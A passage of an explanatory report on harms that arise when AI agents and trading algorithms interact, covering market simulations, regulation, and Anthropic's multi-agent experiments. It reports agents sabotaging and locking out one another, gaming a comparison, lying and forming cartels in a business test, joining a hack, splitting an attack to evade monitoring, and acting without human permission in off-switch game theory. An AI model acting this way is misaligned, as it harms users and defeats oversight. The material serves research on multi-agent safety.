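When the AI models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd. This independence came partly from a mistake. In one case the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales, and an agent with a bad signal reasoned that the asset was still worth 30, because its signal had a 30% chance of being wrong. But the price already implied only a 15.52% chance that the asset was worth 100. Adding the bad signal reduces that chance to

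0.3 × 0.1552 / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 0.073

The asset was therefore worth about 7, so the agent lost money on average by buying it at 15.52. Testing one agent with a list of past trades would reveal this error.

Correcting the error can bring herding back. When Hansen and Lee told the models whenever copying would be profitable, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions in the version with an unsure dealer. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, so a trading firm would have good reason to give its models the same advice.

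Less herding does not necessarily mean more varied reactions among traders, which Hansen and Lee suggest AI might produce. Agents that follow their own signals 97% of the time will nearly all make the same trade if they receive the same signal. This is roughly what happened when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false comments.

### A run on an investment fund

In a run, investors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could either withdraw 1 immediately or wait. The fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 for each 1 it paid out, so early withdrawals hurt everyone who waited. If W investors withdrew, each of the others received

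(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2 × θ

θ measures how well the fund's investments do. If θ is 0.55 and nobody withdraws, everyone who waits receives 1.10. If 29 investors withdraw, the one who waits receives only 0.72. Each investor therefore does better by making the same choice as the others, whether they all wait or all withdraw.

The researchers compared Q-learning programs, which learned over 500,000 rounds, with copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. Both kinds behaved well when tested as the only investor who could withdraw: they withdrew when θ was below about 0.5 and waited when it was higher.

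When 30 Q-learning programs played together, they all withdrew unless θ was above about 0.56. At θ = 0.55, each received 1 instead of the 1.10 it would have received if they had all waited. This is an unusually clear interaction harm because each kind of program chose correctly alone, and no program in the group could have done better by changing only its own choice.

The copies of DeepSeek R1 did not act together, even though they had identical instructions and settings chosen to minimise randomness. When θ was between about 0.5 and 0.77, some waited because they expected the others to wait, while others withdrew because they feared a run or thought either outcome equally likely. Sharing a model therefore does not guarantee correlated behaviour, at least when the right choice depends on guessing what others will do.

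The Q-learning programs did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, the fund earned a return of 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, so the average payoff was unchanged. The programs withdrew at many values of θ where waiting was better on average, whatever the others did. DeepSeek R1 behaved almost exactly as before.

This failure comes from how each program learns. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program correctly estimates that waiting is worth 1.6 on average. Each default reduces the estimate by 10%, so five in a row lower it to about 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, but the programs play hundreds of thousands of rounds. Once withdrawing looks better, the program seldom waits again, so it may never correct its estimate.

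The bias can arise without other investors, so a tester could find it in a single program, but only if the test includes defaults. Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI matters for financial stability, and their results support this for the two types they tested. The language-model results come from one model, and its copies withdrew less often when the researchers described the same choice without mentioning finance.

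### Traders that hold back

Trading programs can also learn to avoid competing with one another. A trader who knows that a share is undervalued makes money by buying it, but each purchase pushes the price up and reduces the profit on later purchases. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two Q-learning programs in this position, both of which knew the share's true value, alongside other traders who bought and sold at random.

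Suppose the share is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit ordered raises the price by 1. If the two programs compete, each orders 3.33 units, the price rises by 6.67, and each earns 11.1. If each orders only 2.5 units, the price rises by 5 and each earns 12.5. But if one orders 2.5, the other can earn 14.1 by ordering 3.75. Holding back together is therefore profitable but hard to sustain, like keeping prices high in Calvano's market. Holding back also makes the price less informative, because it reflects only half of what the programs know instead of two-thirds.

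The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. Average profits were above the competitive level at every level of random trading, and were highest when there was very little of it or a great deal.

When there was little random trading, a program could infer from the price that its rival had probably placed a large order. It then traded heavily too, which reduced both programs' profits, so each had a reason to avoid placing large orders.

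When there was a lot of random trading, the programs mistakenly held back, like the pricing programs that explored too little. If random trades made a large order lose money, the program avoided orders of that size afterwards, but if the order made money by chance, the program repeated it until its estimate became accurate. Because large orders have more variable results, the programs tended to stop placing them.

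Testing one trading program alone could reveal the learning error, but the retaliation would probably appear only with a rival that could learn. The program's caution would look correct in such a test, because the only informed trader in a market should hold back when no rival can take the profit. A tester could still find the learning error by adding a lot of random trading and checking whether the program's orders became too small even for a lone trader.

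Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement or intent. That is reasonable given the word's ordinary meaning, but it doesn't explain the simulated profits or the less informative prices. A stronger reason for caution is that both programs used the same method and settings, and needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during American trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years. Training in simulations would be faster, but as with pricing programs, the learned behavior might not carry over to new rivals.

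*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* extends this research to programs that plan ahead. In the paper, informed traders buy together to create a bubble, attract investors who buy because prices are rising, and then sell together. If real programs learned to do this, each would profit from a manipulation that harms other investors, so it would be hard to call them sound.

### How much trading AI does on its own

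No good public figures show how much trading AI systems did without human approval in late 2026. Automated trading is common, and Anand and colleagues say Q-learning is already widely used in it. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Neither report shows how many firms let a language model choose and place trades by itself.

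Goldstein (2026), who co-wrote the work on collusion, told a European Central Bank forum that a lack of data makes it hard to study AI traders in real markets. Anand and colleagues want firms to disclose which types of AI they use, because regulators cannot otherwise judge the risk. The experiments show how AI traders could cause trouble, but there is very little evidence on whether they have.

### Three agents rewriting one program

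When agents share a workspace, one agent can undo another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. They did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Some stopped the others' programs repeatedly, blocked their accounts or disguised their own code as harmless. Wikipedia's Mathbot and FrescoBot had also undone each other's work, but neither tried to disable the other.

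How the conflicts ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. Agents running Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out before making peace, so a truce did not always mean that the agents had behaved well.

A truce could also leave some users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. An agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When it won, the others gave up their assignments.

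Anthropic does not report how a single agent behaved in this setting. An agent working alone would presumably have finished the rewrite without sabotaging anyone. Each assignment was reasonable by itself, but the people giving the instructions created a conflict by asking for the same program to be moved to three different languages.

The agents themselves were flawed. One running Mythos Preview noted that removing the other agents' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and a careful worker would have stopped there and asked a person. A tester could check whether an agent does so by running it against a simple script that keeps undoing its changes. The agent's owner could write this test without knowing which other agents would be present, because conflicting changes are common in shared software.

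### Groups that miss what one member knows

Another of Anthropic's experiments includes a better comparison with an agent working alone. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. The agents discussed the options and then voted. The researchers ran this 400 times per model.

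A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In groups running Mythos 5, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with only 17% to 36% in groups running the other models. Four members voting by coin toss would have given the better option at least three votes about 31% of the time.

The agents could evidently weigh the facts, so they would have passed an ordinary test of judgement. According to Anthropic, such groups fail because members do not share what only they know, or do not press the point once the others agree. These are habits of individual agents, but they matter only in a group. A tester could look for them by giving one agent a decisive fact and placing that agent among others scripted to disagree.

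In a different test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted colleagues, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The test involved only one real agent, but the weakness it revealed would matter in a group.

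However, correcting that weakness could make group decisions worse, because an agent that becomes more suspicious of a source that contradicts the others may also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. Passing one test would therefore be little evidence that an agent would pass the other.

### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of a model can also interfere with one another when they make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game where agents could cooperate with or betray one another, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

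The effect was more serious when agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they began submitting job requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A single agent making requests at that rate might have caused little trouble on a quiet system, but its owner could still have seen that the rate was excessive. A limit on each agent's requests would have helped.

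Newer models did not always coordinate better. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the changes often conflicted and few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with real sharing of code. The games were poor in every case, so neither a high acceptance rate nor code sharing guaranteed a useful product.

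Groups can also be useful. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, share findings and check one another's work. The group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it generated about four times as much text and searched more widely. In code that both methods covered, the cost per flaw was similar. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a developer would have reason to use both.

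Nearly all these groups consisted of copies of one Claude model with similar instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. In Ross's study, capable models from different developers were highly correlated, which suggests that some similarity would remain, though that study concerned trading.

### Fifteen kinds of group failure

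In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They simulated 15 kinds of failure, including sellers keeping prices high, teams neglecting a minority's expertise, and messages losing their meaning as agents passed them on. They repeated each test several times, keeping the agents' roles and goals the same and changing only features of the interaction, such as which agents could communicate with each other.

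In one test, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Two agents could end up favouring each other while the rest waited or paid more. Instructing the agents to behave fairly was often not enough to prevent this while the rules still rewarded it. In group discussions, the majority tended to prevail over better-informed members, even when the moderating agent had initially disagreed with the majority.

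Teams whose agents had fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents followed clear instructions well, and they divided the work among themselves when the instructions were very vague. When roles were partly specified, the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they already had. Testing an agent only with very clear and very vague instructions would miss this problem.

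A tester could check for two of the failures that Huang and colleagues describe by running one agent with scripted partners. In one, an agent with private information leaves out or invents details to increase its own reward. In the other, an agent keeps following its original instructions after circumstances have made them unsafe. Their claim that such failures cannot be predicted from any single agent is therefore too strong for these examples. It is more convincing for the queue, where the harm to other users depends on two agents favouring each other.

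### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, describes evidence from deployed systems as limited. Later evidence has added a little. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired its experiment with three agents and one program, but does not say how often such conflicts occur or how much damage they do.

AI agents also coordinated with one another during security tests in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents became more capable by sharing what they had found, and that there is no evidence any of them tried to report or stop the group. An agent that joins an attack it should have refused is unsafe by itself. Testing it alone could reveal its willingness to take part, but would still underestimate the damage it could do with the others'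 help.

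## Why approving each system separately misses these failures

Firms that trade by algorithm have to test their programs before using them, and the leading AI companies publish safety tests of their models. Almost all of these tests examine one firm's program or one model at a time.

### What current approvals test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets the EU's testing rules for trading programs. Before a firm uses a new or substantially changed program, someone chosen by its senior managers must authorise it, so the approval comes from the firm rather than a regulator.

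The firm must test the program away from live trading to make sure that it does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and does not "contribute to disorderly trading conditions". It also checks that the program exchanges data correctly with the trading venue, and sets limits on the program's orders and positions before launch. Once a year it tests whether its systems can handle twice their highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

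Some of these duties concern the whole market. Besides avoiding disorder, a firm must monitor its live trading for signs of disorder, with alerts within five seconds, and must be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market. But RTS 6 does not require a firm to test its program against other firms' programs. The yearly test measures capacity, so a program could pass by handling a surge in trading even if its own orders would make that surge worse.

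*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, lists changes after which a firm should test its system again, such as new decision rules, new markets, a different data supplier or a retrained machine-learning component. All its examples are changes made by the firm, its suppliers or its trading venues. It doesn't list changes to a rival's program, which a firm would seldom know about.

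The American market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must normally control these checks itself, and its chief executive certifies them every year.

The SEC adopted *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) six months after the flash crash. It gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also cited the crash, but mainly to illustrate how fast an error could spread. Price limits on orders might have prevented some of that day's trades at a penny. But the fund meant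 to sell, and it sold futures, which the rule does not cover.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, does take other traders into account. Its factors for setting order limits include available liquidity and how long liquidity takes to return, both of which depend on what other firms' programs do.

The EU's AI Act adds little regulation of trading programs. It will require high-risk AI systems to pass an assessment before sale, but ESMA notes that AI trading is not currently on the high-risk list, which the EU reviews every year. The Act's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in 2025, does list collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model risky.

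AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation found that only one card, for Anthropic's Opus 5, included basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. In that test, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. The test with rivals exposed a fault in a single model, which its developer could then fix.

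Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed 40 standard tests of agent safety in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) and found that most use restricted, simulated settings. They argue that tests of one agent cannot predict the risks of several agents together. They also ran 12 models through four single-agent tests and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1), so whether a model looks safe depends partly on which test the approver picks.

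### A test keeps the surroundings fixed

Most tests of a single component give it prices, voltages or messages that do not depend on what it does. In use, its actions often affect these inputs, and small differences between components can then have very large effects.

Suppose two programs react to each other. When the second program's output rises by 1, the first's rises by 0.8, and when the first's rises by 1, the second's rises by 1.1. These two factors are the programs' gains, and the loop gain is their product, 0.88. Now add a lasting disturbance of 1 to the first program's output, such as a permanent increase in its costs. One trip around the loop adds 0.88, the next adds 0.88 × 0.88, and so on. The total effect is

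1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.3

If the gains are 0.9 and 1.2 instead of 0.8 and 1.1, the loop gain is 1.08 and the sum grows without limit. After 20 trips around the loop, the effect is about 50 times the original disturbance. But a tester who held each program's input fixed would see only that each gain had risen by 0.1.

In control engineering, the small-gain condition requires the product of the gains in a loop to stay below 1. A loop that meets this condition cannot run away, though one that fails it may still be stable because reactions in opposite directions can cancel out. The condition cannot be checked from one program's gain alone. A program with a gain of 1.1 is safe with a partner at 0.8, where the product is 0.88, but may not be safe with one at 0.95, where the product is 1.045.

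Loop gain can also change while the programs run. In the flash crash, it rose as intermediaries resold contracts more often, so a test at the ordinary resale rate would have underestimated the gain that afternoon.

### Guarantees that depend on the other parts

A mathematical proof can cover far more situations than a test, but a proof about one component still needs to specify what the others will send it. Engineers often use a method called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove that a component will behave in a certain way if the others behave as assumed, then check that the others do behave that way.

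Approving each system separately can miss failures when the assumptions are circular, so that each system's guarantee depends on the other system's behavior. Suppose each of two pricing programs is guaranteed to charge at most $50 whenever its rival charges at most $50. Both could charge $1 million without breaking either guarantee, because neither guarantee applies once the rival's price is above $50.

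The argument becomes valid if each program responds only to its rival's previous price and both start at $50 or less. The first pair of prices then keeps the second pair within the limit, the second keeps the third, and so on. A proof can therefore use circular assumptions if it has a sound starting point and each step depends only on earlier ones.

In the cases so far, false assumptions did more damage than circular ones. A Q-learning program is guaranteed to find the best price only if its rival's strategy never changes, but a second Q-learning program changes its strategy as it learns. The designers of Virginia's data centres had not allowed for routine attempts to restore power on the line. The designers of Spain's automatic power cuts had planned for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage.

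### Combinations multiply

Testing the systems together takes many more tests than testing each one separately. Twenty systems form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 groups of three. An update to one system changes 19 of the pairs and 171 of the groups of three. If each system's owner updates it once a month, retesting every changed combination after each update would take 4,560 tests of pairs and 41,040 tests of groups of three a year.

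Testing systems in pairs would not show how larger groups behave either. In Lee's pricing experiment, Gemini charged much less in the market with all four models than when paired with any one of the others. Lee tested 11 of the 35 possible line-ups of those four models in a market with four sellers. Adding a fifth model would raise the number of possible line-ups to 70.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many systems never interact, and in a large market most traders affect one another only through prices and waiting orders, so a tester may need to simulate only the other traders' overall behaviour. This works as long as that behaviour stays the same, but market makers changed theirs during the flash crash.

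Small updates are also easy to overlook. ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material but untested change to a program. The same can happen across several firms. If one owner raises a gain from 0.8 to 0.9 and another raises a gain from 1.1 to 1.2, each may reasonably consider its own change minor, but together they turn a stable loop into one that can run away.

### Similar systems fail together

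Suppose ten power plants each disconnect wrongly in 1% of grid faults, and the grid can cope with losing three of them. If the plants fail independently, the chance that four or more disconnect in the same fault is about 1 in 500,000. If they all have the same settings and respond identically, the chance is 1 in 100. A tester who examined one plant would measure 1% in both cases.

Approval can make systems more alike. Before the Blue Cut fire, many inverter manufacturers read the same line of a standard as requiring inverters to disconnect immediately. Rules for trading firms could have a similar effect. A firm might satisfy RTS 6 by showing that it can shut down its trading program on an ordinary day without causing disorder. But if many firms shut down at the same price limit, they could leave the market with few orders, as they did in 2010.

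Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can run many copies of an AI agent from one specification, so a flaw in it appears in every copy. Human employees are more likely to make different mistakes. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that agents may behave well until they all encounter the same bad influence, such as something in a shared code repository, and then all misbehave. Its main evidence is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a security test. Some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, but the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat on the task, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

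### Nobody approves the whole

These rules usually make each firm responsible only for its own business. An American broker limits its own exposure and that of its customers, and a European firm authorises its own programs. A firm that stops trading in a falling market protects itself, but other investors bear much of the loss caused by its missing orders. The firm has little reason to study those losses before approving its program, and usually lacks the data to do so.

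Assigning responsibility afterwards is also hard. ESMA wants supervisors to be able to link disorderly trading to a particular strategy, but acknowledges that this is difficult when several algorithms run at once. Reid and colleagues go further and argue that some failures have no single point of failure.

Interacting agents may all belong to one organisation, belong to different owners who have agreed on shared rules, or meet on the open internet with no common authority. One owner can test the whole combination without anyone else's cooperation only in the first case.

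Even a single overseer can miss a harm by checking the parts separately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide an attack into harmless-looking tasks and then given those tasks to other Claude agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic's monitoring failed because of this division. The hackers intended the harm, so it was not an accidental result of the agents' interaction, but the monitoring had the same weakness as approving each system separately.

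### Two accounts of system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that two features make a system dangerous. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw, and extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding interactions.

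The Spanish blackout fits this description well. It took less than a minute and a half, and an automatic safeguard raised the voltage further. The pause that ended the fall in E-mini prices also fits, since it gave traders five seconds of slack. But interaction harms evidently do not require much complexity if nobody is watching. The booksellers' loop had two parts and ran about once a day, so anyone who looked could have understood and stopped it.

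Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, arguing that accidents happen because nobody enforced the necessary limits on how the parts behave together, even if each part is reliable. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software probably shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface because the sensors had produced a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew the sensors could do this, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

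Leveson's account is more useful to an approver than Perrow's because it leads the approver to ask which limit was missing and who could have enforced it. For the booksellers, the missing limit was a price ceiling, which either seller could have set. When two independent pricing programs learn to keep prices high, it is hard to name anyone with the authority to set a limit. The account's weakness is that an investigator can nearly always find some missing limit after an accident. Perrow's theory makes a bolder prediction, but complexity and coupling are hard to measure in advance.

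### Agents that accept correction only when alone

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent might have a reason to be corrigible. If it is unsure whether an action would be good, it can do better by letting a person decide, because the person knows more about what people want.

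Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that this does not always carry over to groups. In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one human manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is

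0.4 × (value of the first) + 0.6 × (value of the second)

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes. For example, the manager approves a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time when it is the only one offered.

With a manager this unreliable, an agent launches without permission if its expected gain is more than half the variance of its estimate. Each agent waits when the other is switched off, because its expected gain is then 0.48 and half the variance is 0.5.

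If the second agent launches, the first agent's campaign would change the total by 0.4 × (its own value − the other's value), which has an expected value of 0.384. Half the variance is now 0.16, so the first agent launches too. It expects −0.10 from launching, −0.18 from waiting and −0.48 from scrapping its campaign. Waiting looks bad because the manager might run only the other campaign.

The same calculation for the second agent gives 0.576 against 0.36, so it also launches if the first does. Both launching is the only pair of definite choices in which neither agent could do better by switching alone. An approver who tested either agent with the other switched off would have found it willing to wait.

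This willingness was slight, however, because waiting alone was worth 0.49 and launching was worth 0.48. If the agents expected 0.25 and −0.25 instead, the second would wait even if the first launched. A manager who never made mistakes would also solve the problem, because waiting would then always lead to the best outcome still available. The failure depends on each agent favouring its own project and on the overseer being fallible, and both assumptions are realistic. But the result was derived for idealised agents rather than measured in real ones.

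Fear of what the other agent might do can be enough to leave both sides worse off. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each nation scores 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one system acts, the nation whose system waits scores 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, and when both wait, neither gains by acting alone. But if each expects the other to act, both act, because waiting would score 2 instead of 3.

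### When approving the parts is enough

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of the two campaigns together is the sum of their separate values, as it might be if each had its own budget, then agents that wait when alone also wait together. The proof extends to any number of agents, so under this condition an approver could safely judge each one separately.

They call this result "knife-edge" because a small departure from simple addition can break it. Suppose an agent expects its campaign to be worth 0.4, and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. The expected gain rises to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent stops waiting. An agent that expected 0.3 would reach only 0.45 and would still wait. An approver who required expected values to fall below the threshold by some margin could therefore tolerate small departures from addition.

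A limit on gain works in a similar way. If every program in a loop has a gain of at most 0.9, any two form a loop with a gain of at most 0.81, which multiplies a lasting disturbance by at most about 5.3. Longer loops have lower gains. Approvers wouldn't need to know which programs will interact. But the limit has to cover each program's combined response to all the others. If three programs each responded with a gain of 0.9 to each of the other two, a disturbance that moved all three equally would grow by a factor of 1.8 every round.

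Such a limit has drawbacks. It would have ruled out bordeebook's markup, which probably had a sensible purpose. It would also miss harms that don't involve runaway feedback, as when Calvano's pricing programs settled at steady prices that were too high.

Fixed caps also hold when systems are combined. A pricing program with a ceiling of $200 will not charge more than that, whatever its rivals do. Many of the limits in RTS 6 and the American rule are fixed caps, and they are a good defence against a faulty program. But many firms can still harm a market together while each stays within its own limits.

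Choosing the right number can still require a study of the whole system, as it did for NERC's limit on how slowly inverters may recover.

Testing each system alone may also be enough when systems hardly interact. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in mid-2026 and found that those using several AI agents for customer service usually had one agent pass the complete case to the next. Often only one agent was active at a time, which gave the agents little opportunity to cause harm by interacting.

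### The cases compared

In the table, a component counts as faulty if its owner could have found the problem without knowing what the other systems would do.

| Case | What a test of one part showed, or would have shown | Why it missed the harm | Was a component at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booksellers' prices | Sensible prices against a fixed rival | Fixed surroundings | Partly: neither program had a price ceiling |
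| Flash crash, futures | A common selling method that looked reasonable on ordinary days | False assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more | Yes: the fund's program ignored price and time |
| Flash crash, single shares | Automatic stops that worked as intended | Similar systems; nobody approved the whole | Mostly no |
| Q-learning sellers | Good replies to a fixed rival | False assumption that the rival does not learn | No in about half of sessions, doubtful in the rest |
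| Language models as sellers | Near-competitive prices in a single round | Fixed surroundings; many combinations | Sometimes: a few models priced badly even for themselves |
| German petrol stations | No rise in margins where only one of two stations adopted | Fixed surroundings | Unknown |
| RealPage | An inspection would have revealed the use of rivals' confidential data | None: inspecting one product could have been enough | Yes, if the allegations are right |
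| Blue Cut fire | Certified inverters | Similar systems; conflicting standards | Yes for the frequency error, mostly no for the response to low voltage |
| Iberian blackout | Some plants met their requirements and others did not | Fixed surroundings; similar systems; nobody approved the whole | Yes for some plants, no for others |
| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Two protective systems that each worked sensibly | False assumption about voltage dips; separate owners | Partly: a designer could have tested a typical sequence of dips |
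| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Each bot finished its own task | Fixed surroundings | Only a minor fault in Mathbot |
| Simulated shopping market | Good choices from a list ranked by quality | Fixed surroundings | Yes: the shopping agent was biased |
| Simulated run on a fund, without defaults | Correct choices by a lone Q-learning investor | Fixed surroundings; similar systems | No |
| Three Claude agents, one program | No published result for an agent alone | Conflicting instructions that no agent knew about at the start | Yes: the agents sabotaged others' work |

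## Ways to test and limit the combined system

A system-level test runs the components together so that they can react to one another. It can reveal an interaction harm before anyone suffers it, if someone can bring the components together. Limits on a whole market or network can contain harms that no test predicted, though a badly designed limit can cause new problems.

### Simulating a market

In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England ran a system-level test called the system-wide exploratory scenario. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms described how they would respond to a sudden, severe shock in financial markets. The Bank combined their answers, estimated the effect on markets, and asked the firms to respond again. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes such exercises as simulating how firms behave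 once they learn of each other's actions.

An ordinary stress test checks whether one firm would survive a given set of price falls. The Bank's exercise could also show whether the firms' plans, which might each look sensible alone, were compatible. For example, some investors expected to borrow more from banks during the shock, but the banks were unwilling to lend that much.

This method works better for decisions that people make over days than for programs that react in milliseconds. Firms may also act differently in a crisis than they said they would, and a planned exercise cannot easily reproduce the fear that kept some firms out of the market in 2010.

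When the decision-makers are AI agents, a central bank can run them in a simulation instead of asking what they would do. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. BIS, which serves central banks, is building the market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They plan to compare language models with managers that follow fixed rules and to find out what strengthens or weakens correlated behaviour. If both kinds of manager sell together, the cause may be the news or portfolio limits they share rather than the language models. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

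Simulated agents may not closely resemble deployed ones. A firm's trading agent has its own instructions, data, tools and risk limits, and small differences can matter. Different wording changed the prices that Fish's agents charged and how often Anand's simulated investors withdrew. Developers also replace models often. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

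If every simulated fund uses one model with identical instructions, the agents will probably behave more alike than those in a real market. If researchers instead vary the instructions at random, the agents may behave less alike than real ones, because many firms may have copied the same phrase from one supplier.

Researchers could check a simulated market by seeing whether it reproduces a past episode, but they would have to disguise the episode because a language model may recognise it from its training data. They could also ask firms for working copies of their agents. Firms might refuse because a copy could reveal their trading strategy. A firm that knew the test scenarios could also adjust its agent to pass.

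### Joint tests of AI agents

In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to test for behaviour that emerges between AI agents, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests. They want developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and to consider how errors could spread or build up. They also recommend joint tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

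This advice is sensible but omits how many agents to run together, for how long, and what result should count as a failure. These details matter because Lee's 20 runs of one market with four models ended with prices ranging from near-competitive to near-monopoly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that practices for groups of agents are less mature than those for single agents.

Owners who have agreed on shared rules for their agents, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call "federated governance", could include joint tests in those rules. On the open internet, an owner could at least narrow what its agent is allowed to do, which reduces the number of situations to test.

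### Price bands and 24 August 2015

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading or another activity when it crosses a limit. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 they began replacing those pauses with price bands.

For a large company's share, the band normally extends 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges do not allow trades outside the band. If the best buying or selling price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes, then restart it with an auction. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide just after the market opened and just before it closed.

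The bands prevent trades like the most absurd ones of 2010. A share with an average price of $40 cannot trade below $38, so nobody can sell it for a penny. A pause in one share stops buyers and sellers at the same time, as the CME's five-second pause did in 2010.

However, each band covers one security and does not account for its links to others. On 24 August 2015 American share prices fell steeply at the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and whose own shares trade throughout the day. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, much as they link the E-mini to SPY.

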